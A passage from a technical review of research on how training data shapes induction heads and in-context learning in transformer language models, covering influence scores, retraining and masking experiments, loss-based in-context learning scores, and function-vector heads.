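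Masking the second tenth of the ranking instead of the first would directly test for redundancy. Jiang and Zhang found two nearly separate sets of model components whose removal did similar damage, and training samples could be redundant in the same way. If masking the second tenth delayed the head's formation almost as much as masking the first, the top samples would be only one of many sets that could have produced the head.

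### Why summed scores can miss a group's effect

An intervention changes thousands of samples, but each influence score estimates the effect of only one. Researchers usually estimate the group's effect by adding up these scores, but the sum can be wrong even when every individual score is right.

One reason is that removing a group also removes its share of the curvature, which was helping to hold the weights in place. For a quadratic loss with one weight:

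actual shift = predicted shift / (1 − c)

Here c is the share of the total curvature that comes from the group. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2 and 6, removing the 6 takes away a third of the curvature, so the actual shift is 1.5 rather than the predicted 1. If a group supplied 90 percent of the curvature, the actual shift would be ten times the prediction.

The errors can preserve the ranking of groups if c is similar for all of them, but otherwise they can reverse it. For example, a group with a predicted shift of 2 and c = 0.1 actually causes a shift of 2.2, while one with a predicted shift of 1 and c = 0.8 causes a shift of 5.

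Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested summed influence scores on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose training loss has a single minimum. For each of five datasets, they formed 1,700 groups containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the data and retrained the model without each group. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small, sometimes by a lot. They also showed mathematically that the rankings need not match this closely in general.

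Results for neural networks are less reassuring. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) built groups of similar samples, and a list of repetitive files would also be such a group. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation between summed scores and the effects of retraining ranged from strong to near zero. Adding a term for interactions between pairs of samples raised the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67.

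The interaction term is needed because the outcome can be a nonlinear function of the weights. Suppose the loss is w², training has left w at 2, and each of several similar samples lowers w by 1. The slope of the loss is 4, so the summed estimate for two samples is a rise of 8 if they are removed and a fall of 8 if two more are added. Removing two samples raises the loss by 12, from 4 to 16, while adding two more lowers it by only 4, from 4 to 0. For similar, helpful samples, summed scores therefore tend to understate the harm of removal and overstate the benefit of addition.

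Samples can also offset each other, so removing two can have a smaller effect than removing one of them alone. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) calls this cancellation. It uses "amplification" for the opposite case, in which a group's effect is much larger than the sum of its members' effects.

As a result, the samples with the highest individual scores may not form the best group. Heo and colleagues selected 5 percent of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the results on seven tasks, with five seeds each:

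| Selection method | Average score | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest individual influence | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Influence with interactions | 66.9 | 52.7 |

Choosing samples by individual influence did worse than choosing them at random on six of the seven tasks. For induction heads, the top-ranked samples did beat random ones, but a more varied selection might speed up the head's formation more than the top tenth of an MDA ranking does.

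A group's total can also hide differences among its samples. In *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), Choi, Heo and colleagues show that a sum near zero can come from samples that all have weak effects or from strong effects that cancel. They measured these differences by the variance of the scores within the group, and found that summed estimates tended to be less accurate when the variance was higher. They judged accuracy against the response of a network held close to its current predictions and weights, so the finding is weaker evidence about retraining from scratch.

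The high-influence samples all have positive scores, so they don't cancel each other out. But parts of a single sample's score can still cancel, because MDA adds three scores: one for the query and key weights, one for the value weights, and one for the output weights. A sample with scores of 5, −3 and 0 gets the same total as one with 1, 1 and 0. Reporting the three scores separately would show whether the top-ranked samples all help the head in the same way.

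### A correct prediction with the wrong explanation

An experiment on matching brackets by Wang and Murfet shows why it can be a mistake to accept a theory just because a change in the data had the effect the theory predicted.

Small transformers were trained to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly formed, as "(())" is and "(()" isn't. The training data left out every sequence that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as "))((", so two rules fit the data perfectly. The Nested rule accepts only properly nested sequences, while the Equal-Count rule accepts any sequence with as many opening brackets as closing ones. Testing a model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it follows, because a model using Nested rejects them all and has an accuracy near 1, while one using Equal-Count accepts them all and has an accuracy near 0.

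To influence which rule the models learned, Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains a model's weights around a solution. In the Bayesian theory they rely on, if two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ is more probable by a factor of about n raised to the difference in λ, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are about 100 to 1. Applying this to ordinary training assumes that gradient descent favors the same solutions, which is still a hypothesis.

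The plan was to make one rule less likely by raising its λ. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and looked for sequences that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. They found two recognizable types:

- *Almost nested* sequences would be valid except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. They should raise λ for Nested and so favor Equal-Count.
- *Almost equal* sequences have one extra pair of opening or closing brackets, and closing brackets are ahead in the count for most of the sequence. They should raise λ for Equal-Count and so favor Nested.

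Both rules reject both types, so the new sequences give a model no direct evidence about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet generated more of each type and trained 100 models on each dataset, using ten seeds and ten data orderings.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
| More almost nested sequences | 0.004 | Toward Equal-Count |
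| More almost equal sequences | 0.497 | Toward Nested |

Both predictions came true. With more almost nested sequences, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. If the experiment had ended there, it would have looked like a clear success for the theory.

But Wang and Murfet had also measured λ in 15 of the original models on each dataset. As intended, the almost nested sequences raised λ substantially for Nested and hardly at all for Equal-Count. The almost equal sequences were meant to make Equal-Count harder, but they made Nested easier instead, lowering λ for both rules and much more for Nested. The models still shifted in the right direction because only the difference in λ between the two rules matters. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for their straight-line approximation.

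A simpler explanation might predict the same shifts without λ. An almost nested sequence looks fine until its last few brackets, so counting is an easy way to reject it. An almost equal sequence has nearly the right count but is obviously out of order, so checking the order may be easier. Retraining alone can't distinguish this explanation from the one based on λ.

For attention heads, the equivalent safeguard is to measure the step between the data and the head. Chen and colleagues believe that high-influence samples speed up a head's development by adding to a steady push on its weights. Researchers could test this by recording how far each update moves the weights in the direction that improves the probe score. If Chen and colleagues are right, the total movement in that direction when the score begins to rise should be about the same with and without the mask, but the masked run should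 take longer to reach it. If the totals differ a lot, the samples probably work in some other way, even though masking them has the predicted effect.

### When the probe and the test look alike

Chen and colleagues use repeated random tokens both to rank the samples and to test the retrained head.

The result is still informative despite this overlap, because masking the samples could have had no effect. But the overlap limits how far the result generalizes. In the main test, the repeated block is 8 to 20 tokens long, so the token to copy is always 7 to 19 positions back. A name in a novel might last have appeared hundreds of tokens earlier, perhaps in a slightly different form. The samples could help with short, exact repeats but much less with distant or inexact ones.

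The overlap matters more for the finding that the top samples are repetitive. Chen and colleagues derive the gradient for a simplified head whose goal is to attend to the correct earlier token:

gradient for W_Q = (1/√d) × W_K (x_target − x_average) x_currentᵀ

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and x_average is the attention-weighted average of the positions the head can read from. Following this gradient makes the current token's query match the target's key better than the keys of the other positions. A training sample scores highly if its loss pushes the weights in a similar direction, which is often true of repetitive text. A probe made of repeated sequences tends to favor repetitive samples, whether or not they matter most in practice. The retraining runs are much better evidence than the appearance of the top samples that repetitive text affects the head.

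Matlin and colleagues recommend evaluating a data change on kinds of tasks that weren't used to choose the data. For induction heads, one such test could measure the loss on the second mention of a name in unseen novels or news articles. Chen and colleagues found that a general measure of in-context learning on Wikipedia text moved in the same direction as the induction score, which suggests that the effect isn't confined to artificial sequences.

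### Effects through earlier heads

An MDA score covers only the chosen head's weights, but masking a sample removes its effect on every weight in the model. If the induction head then forms late, the cause may be the sample's effect on weights outside that head. For example, a mask that slowed only the previous-token head would also delay the induction head. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, so they may have more such indirect routes.

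Chen and colleagues' retraining results support the claim that the samples affect the induction head, but not the claim that they do so by changing the head's own weights.

Researchers could separate the two routes by masking the samples' gradients for only part of the model:

| Where the mask applies | Delay in a hypothetical result |
|---|---|
| All weights | 90 steps |
| The induction head's weights only | 20 steps |
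| All other weights only | 60 steps |

In this example, most of the delay comes from outside the head. The last 10 steps of delay appear only when both masks apply, so they come from an interaction between the two. The experiment needs little extra compute. The code can calculate gradients separately for the chosen samples and the rest, then apply the chosen samples' gradients only to the weights outside the mask. A less precise check is to follow both heads in the existing runs. If the previous-token head falls behind first, an indirect effect is more likely.

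### Larger models and other data

Chen and colleagues retrained only models with up to 160 million parameters. Their lists of top samples for the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models therefore show which samples score highly, but not what happens when they are left out of training.

Some evidence suggests that training data has similar effects on models of different sizes. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 1/175 of the compute, mostly agreed with models of 760 million about which training data gave lower losses. On some tests, this held even when the small models' answers were no better than guesses. Models with 40 million parameters agreed less well with the large ones on two question-answering tests.

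In image classifiers, influence scores from networks 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest network's behavior almost as well as its own scores did, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.21. Both correlations are low, so the result is stronger evidence that small models can replace large ones in this method than that the method is accurate.

These results concern a model's overall losses, which can respond to data in the same way even if different heads are responsible. They make it plausible that repetitive text speeds up copying in a 7-billion-parameter model, but provide little evidence about any particular head. Even in the 160M Pythia model, some heads exchanged roles when the data changed.

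Retraining a larger model only until its induction heads form may take less compute than expected. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations for 5 billion tokens, the late end of the usual range for induction heads. That is about 67 hours on one A100 processor running at 40 percent of its peak speed, somewhat less than the 80 hours that MDA scoring took at this size. Twelve such runs, enough for three arms with four seeds each, would take about 800 GPU-hours, the same as all of Chen and colleagues' experiments. The ranking should come from a checkpoint saved while the heads are forming. The public OLMo checkpoints probably start too late, and a ranking from one would show what strengthens an existing head rather than what builds it.

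A claim about a type of text also has to hold for other training data. Matlin and colleagues make this point about Coalson and colleagues' work on toxic language, which reused the same selected tokens across model sizes but always within one collection of text. Similarly, Chen and colleagues tested their synthetic samples only in models trained on Pythia's data. Adding the samples to less repetitive web text would show whether they also help where copying is less useful.

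### Claims and the evidence they need

Matlin and colleagues distinguish five types of evidence about training data: estimates of which data contributed, explanations of what that data has in common, predictions of unseen outcomes, controlled changes to the data, and accounts of how the data shapes the model's computation. Having one type doesn't establish the others, and researchers don't have to collect them in order. For example, a change to the data can be useful before anyone knows why it works. The table applies these types to claims about the origins of induction heads.

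| Claim | Type of evidence | Test it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| These samples pushed the head in a helpful direction | Contribution | Scores from inside the formation window, checked by leaving single samples out of updates | Stable rankings, but no check of single samples |
| The samples matter because they are repetitive | Explanation | Separate masks for samples with high influence but ordinary repetition, and the reverse | Inspection, and a matched control for insertion only |
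| Scores predict the effect of new groups of samples | Prediction | Predictions made before retraining on groups that played no part in choosing the method | None for heads, and mixed results for other outcomes |
| Removing the samples delays the head | Controlled change | Targeted and control runs with several seeds, continued until the scores level off | Consistent delays or weakening in four models, without repeated seeds |
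| The head needs the pattern | Controlled change | Token masking throughout training, with a random-token control | Heads almost absent in Wang and Murfet's models, without that control |
| The samples are enough to produce the head | Controlled change | Adding them to data that otherwise produces no head | None |
| The samples act through the head's own weights | Computation | Separate gradient masks for the head and the rest of the model | Scores specific to induction heads, but no separate masks |
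| The same samples matter in a larger model | Controlled change | Retraining at that size | Lists of top samples at 1 and 7 billion parameters, without retraining |

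## Inferring what a head does from changes to its training data

Some researchers retrain models to learn what a head does, as well as where it came from. They change the training data, see a head and an ability change together, and conclude that the ability depends on the head. Chen and colleagues make this argument for induction heads and in-context learning. They call their result direct causal evidence for a link that others had mostly observed as a correlation.

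### The in-context learning result

Their measure compares the loss late in a passage with the loss near its start:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − average loss over the first 50 tokens

If the first 50 tokens have an average loss of 5.0 nats and token 500 has a loss of 4.2, the score is −0.8. A more negative score means the model gains more from the earlier text. Olsson and colleagues, who introduced this kind of score, used the loss at the 50th token instead of an average. The first few tokens of a passage are hard to predict because they have almost no context, so averaging over them usually gives a larger gap, and scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

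Chen and colleagues calculated the score on Wikipedia text, using the same masking and insertion settings as in their induction-head experiments. In-context learning got worse when masking hindered the induction head and improved when extra samples strengthened the head. They conclude that changing how induction heads form "directly governs" in-context learning, but add that hidden confounders remain possible. A confounder here is anything else that changing the data altered and that also affects the score.

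### Other routes from the data to the ability

The argument works only if the data affects the ability through the head and in no other way. In a simple linear model:

change in ability = (change in head × head's effect on ability) + effect through the rest of the model

Suppose masking some training samples lowers a head's prefix-matching score by 0.2 and worsens in-context learning by 0.1 nats. If masking affects in-context learning only through this head, each unit of prefix-matching score improves in-context learning by 0.5 nats. But if the masked samples also trained other components, and those account for the whole 0.1 nats, the head has no effect. The retraining results would be the same in both cases.

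Chen and colleagues found that masking the samples hurt both the head and the score, while inserting extra copies helped both. Seeing effects in both directions makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't show that the head caused the change in score. If the samples also train other components, masking should weaken those components too, and extra copies should strengthen them.

Other routes are likely in this case. The samples chosen for one induction head also changed the model's other induction heads, so the result applies at most to the whole group. Previous-token heads could be another route, because they provide input to induction heads but can also have other functions, such as joining the fragments of a word. When Şahin and colleagues removed the two strongest previous-token heads from an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. A sample that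 trains previous-token heads could therefore improve in-context learning even if the induction head's weights never changed.

### Removing the head after retraining

One way to separate the routes is to remove the head from both the ordinary model and the retrained one. The table gives hypothetical values for how much lower the loss is late in a passage than early, in nats:

| Training | Head intact | Head removed |
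|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Samples masked, with an effect only through the head | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Samples masked, with effects elsewhere too | 0.30 | 0.17 |

With the head intact, masking the samples raises the loss by 0.10 nats in both cases. If the samples affect the loss only through the head, this difference disappears when the head is removed. In the last row, a difference of 0.08 nats remains, so most of the effect comes from other parts of the model.

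Chen and colleagues removed the induction head from their altered 14M runs, but they measured only how well the model copied random tokens. That connects the head to copying, not to the in-context learning score. They could repeat the test on Wikipedia text with their existing checkpoints, using very little compute. Since other heads can compensate for a removed one, they should also remove all the induction heads together and compare the result with removing random heads from the same layers.

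Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, combined retraining with this kind of ablation. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, with three seeds each. In some runs, they added snippets made of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. The chance of adding a snippet before each natural passage started at 50 percent and fell steadily to zero. All runs at a given model size had the same number of updates, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

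In the two smaller sizes, models trained with snippets tended to have slightly more induction heads, and to have them in earlier layers. These models did about as well as the ordinary models on few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples, though they should have done better if stronger copying heads meant better in-context learning. At 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model was clearly better on a set of 19 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list. But it also had more induction heads than the models with snippets, so that result doesn't show that stronger heads fail to help.

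Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer, or an equal number of random heads, and measured the change in the average score on the 19 tasks:

| Model | Training | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | Ordinary | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13B | With copying snippets | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | Ordinary | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5B | With copying snippets | −10.3% | +3.8% |
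| 1B | Ordinary | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1B | With copying snippets | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The ordinary models depended more on these heads at every size. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets produced several interchangeable copying heads, none of them essential. A data change can therefore make a type of head more active without making the model rely on it more.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Removing random heads from the smallest ordinary model raised its score by 17 percent, which suggests a lot of noise. Sabry and Belz also removed at least one head from every layer, including layers with no real induction head. In the smallest ordinary model, only 3 of the 12 removed heads had a positive induction score. The models trained with snippets also predicted natural text worse, so training on less natural text may have canceled out some of the benefit of the extra copying.

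Another option is to change the head and leave the data alone. Masking the chosen samples' gradients for the head's weights only, as suggested earlier, comes close to this. More forceful methods can backfire. When Şahin and colleagues penalized the attention pattern of an induction head, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still learned to copy by reading from a neighboring position, so a low score does not prove that copying has gone. In a 160-million-parameter model, they reset any head whose score passed 0.3, and the model formed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

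### Training with less reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues tested more directly whether in-context learning depends on copying. Their method, Hapax, is the loss mask described earlier, which excludes from the loss the 31.7 percent of training tokens that complete a repeated pair. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way for 19,900 steps and compared it with an ordinary model with the same settings and seed.

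The mask removes practice at copying, and the loss that remains also penalizes copying. In the *Harry Potter* passage, the mask drops the loss on "Dursley" after a repeated "Mrs", where copying gives the right answer, but keeps it on "Potter" at the first "Mrs Potter", where copying gives the wrong one. Whenever a token that still counts toward the loss follows a word that has appeared before, repeating what came after that word last time is a mistake. The model's accuracy on repeated natural text fell as training went on, which is consistent with this penalty. The penalty matters for claims about why induction heads are missing, but it doesn't weaken the test of what a model can learn without them.

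At the end of training, accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66 percent lower than in the ordinary model. To check that this didn't come simply from training on fewer tokens, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with equally many random tokens masked. At step 5,000, the results were:

| Training | Copying accuracy | Loss on held-out text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
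| Random tokens masked | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Copyable tokens masked | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Removing nearly a third of the training signal at random made almost no difference, so the drop in copying must be due to which tokens were chosen.

Şahin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the model could still learn from examples when it had to produce its own answer. For instance, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". They used 34 such tasks, with five examples in each prompt. In some tasks, the right answer often appears among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that excluded it.

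| Tasks | Answer may appear: ordinary | Answer may appear: Hapax | Answer kept out: ordinary | Answer kept out: Hapax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The overall result depends on whether the right answer can appear in the examples. If it can, a model can score points by repeating a label from them, but if it is kept out, repeating a label is always wrong. On a sentiment classification task, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6 to 2.7 percent when the right label was missing from the examples, while the Hapax model's rose from 17.4 to 36.8 percent. Hapax's seven-point advantage across all tasks is therefore partly due to the test penalizing copying.

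Translation and word-form tasks are a fairer comparison because their answers rarely appear in the examples, and the scores barely change between versions. The Hapax model did somewhat better on both. When answers were kept out of the examples, the two models also began to improve at about the same point in training. The Hapax model was usually worse on tasks that require picking an item out of the prompt, as expected.

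The Hapax model retained some copying ability. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, and their scores rose abruptly. In the Hapax model, only one head passed 0.8, and it took about 1,800 steps to emerge. Of the ten heads with the highest scores in the Hapax model, six attended to the right place but made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

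Part of the surviving attention pattern may come from the random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues chose an early layer with a strong previous-token head in a partly trained model and inserted that layer's output into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect was small, but two of the three strongest heads in the final Hapax model were among those whose scores rose.

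Because some copying remained, the tasks might still have depended on it. A stricter version of Hapax also masked pairs of similar tokens, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It masked 52.5 percent of tokens and reduced copying accuracy by 89 percent. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9 percent, or 12.8 percent with answers kept out. That is well below ordinary Hapax, but such a heavy mask also removes a lot of training unrelated to copying. The strict model still named 29.1 percent of capitals correctly, against 29.6 percent for the ordinary model, so at least that task needs very little copying.

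The main comparison used one seed, and its confidence intervals cover variation between test questions, not between training runs. Two more seeds, run on different hardware for 18,000 steps, gave similar patterns. Eight and nine heads passed 0.8 in the ordinary models, compared with one and two in the Hapax models. Results were also consistent for a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, where Hapax scored 25.2 percent against 23.0 percent for ordinary training, and 30.3 against 18.4 percent with answers kept out. With so few runs, a gap of one or two points could easily be chance, but a general collapse of in-context learning would have been obvious.

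### What the loss-based score measures

Şahin and colleagues also measured how much lower the loss was at token 500 than at token 50. In the ordinary models trained with the extra seeds, this gap rose to 0.45 nats by step 1,600 and then stayed near 0.42. In the Hapax models, it stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative. The Hapax models could still learn new tasks from examples, even though this measure alone would suggest that Hapax had destroyed in-context learning.

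They then recalculated the gap using only passages in which copying could predict neither token. The ordinary model no longer made a sudden jump, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The loss-based score therefore mostly measures copying. A later token has more text before it, so it is more likely to complete a pair that has already appeared. As a result, a model that learns to copy improves more at token 500 than at token 50, even if it learns nothing else.

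The score can also mislead because it is the later loss minus the early loss. If the early loss rises from 5.0 to 5.2 while the later loss stays at 4.2, the score goes from −0.8 to −1.0, and a model that has become worse appears better at in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues saw something similar in small models, where removing most heads other than the induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. They suggest that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of language or the earlier text, so when a model loses some of that knowledge, the earlier text improves its predictions more. Researchers should report the early and late losses separately.

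Together, the experiments by Chen and colleagues and Şahin and colleagues support the claim that repetitive text strengthens induction heads and copying, and that better copying improves the loss-based score. This claim is narrower than the one about in-context learning in general. Chen and colleagues' result fits it well because induction heads and a measure of copying changed together. The result doesn't show that induction heads support learning a new task from examples, and Hapax is evidence that much of that ability can develop without strong induction heads.

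### Function-vector heads

Ablations in fully trained models suggest that another type of head, the function-vector head, helps models learn from examples in a prompt. It carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital". To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then insert the average into prompts with shuffled example answers and measure how much it raises the probability of the correct answer.

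*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups hardly overlapped. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 percent for both function-vector and induction scores. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two scores were related.

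This relationship can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they kept the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt accuracy substantially. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablations, so some of the damage they found may have come from removing those heads.

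The same caution applies to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, in which Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2. In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. These are the results for Llama with ten examples:

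| Change to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7% |
| The same heads kept, with only their induction pattern blocked | 65.3% |
| Random 1% of heads removed, from the same layers | 85.9% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. In the third row, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier in the prompt. This lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the heads, which is good evidence that the attention pattern matters for this task. On ordinary language tasks, models without their induction heads did little better with examples than without them.

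The two studies' results may differ because the answers to their tasks come from different places. "Foo" and "Bar" mean nothing outside the prompt, so the model has to retrieve them from the examples, and induction heads are well suited to that. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require an answer the model learned in training. However, Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablations, and those heads might use the same attention pattern as induction heads, so it is still uncertain which tasks depend on which heads.

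The loss-based score behaved differently from few-shot accuracy in Yin and Steinhardt's tests too. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the score more than removing function-vector heads did. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. This appears to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results, which come from models about this small. The difference may come from timing, since Yin and Steinhardt tested fully trained models, while Chen and colleagues tested models whose heads were still forming. Removing the heads from the retrained checkpoints would help settle this.

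Induction heads might also matter early in training and become less important later. Across the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores at first and lost them as they took on the new role, while no head changed in the other direction. They suggest that learning to copy may help a model learn the more complex job of function-vector heads, an idea we can't test by removing heads from a finished model.

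Hapax partly tests whether function-vector heads depend on induction heads. Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads still formed in their Hapax models, and that removing them still hurt performance on the tasks with generated answers. Function-vector heads therefore don't require a sudden rise of strong induction heads, although the weaker induction heads that survived may have been enough. Chen and colleagues' experiments can't answer the question because the head scores they report stop at step 3,000 or earlier. They would have to continue the masked and unmasked runs past step 16,000 to find out whether an early delay in induction heads also delays function-vector heads.
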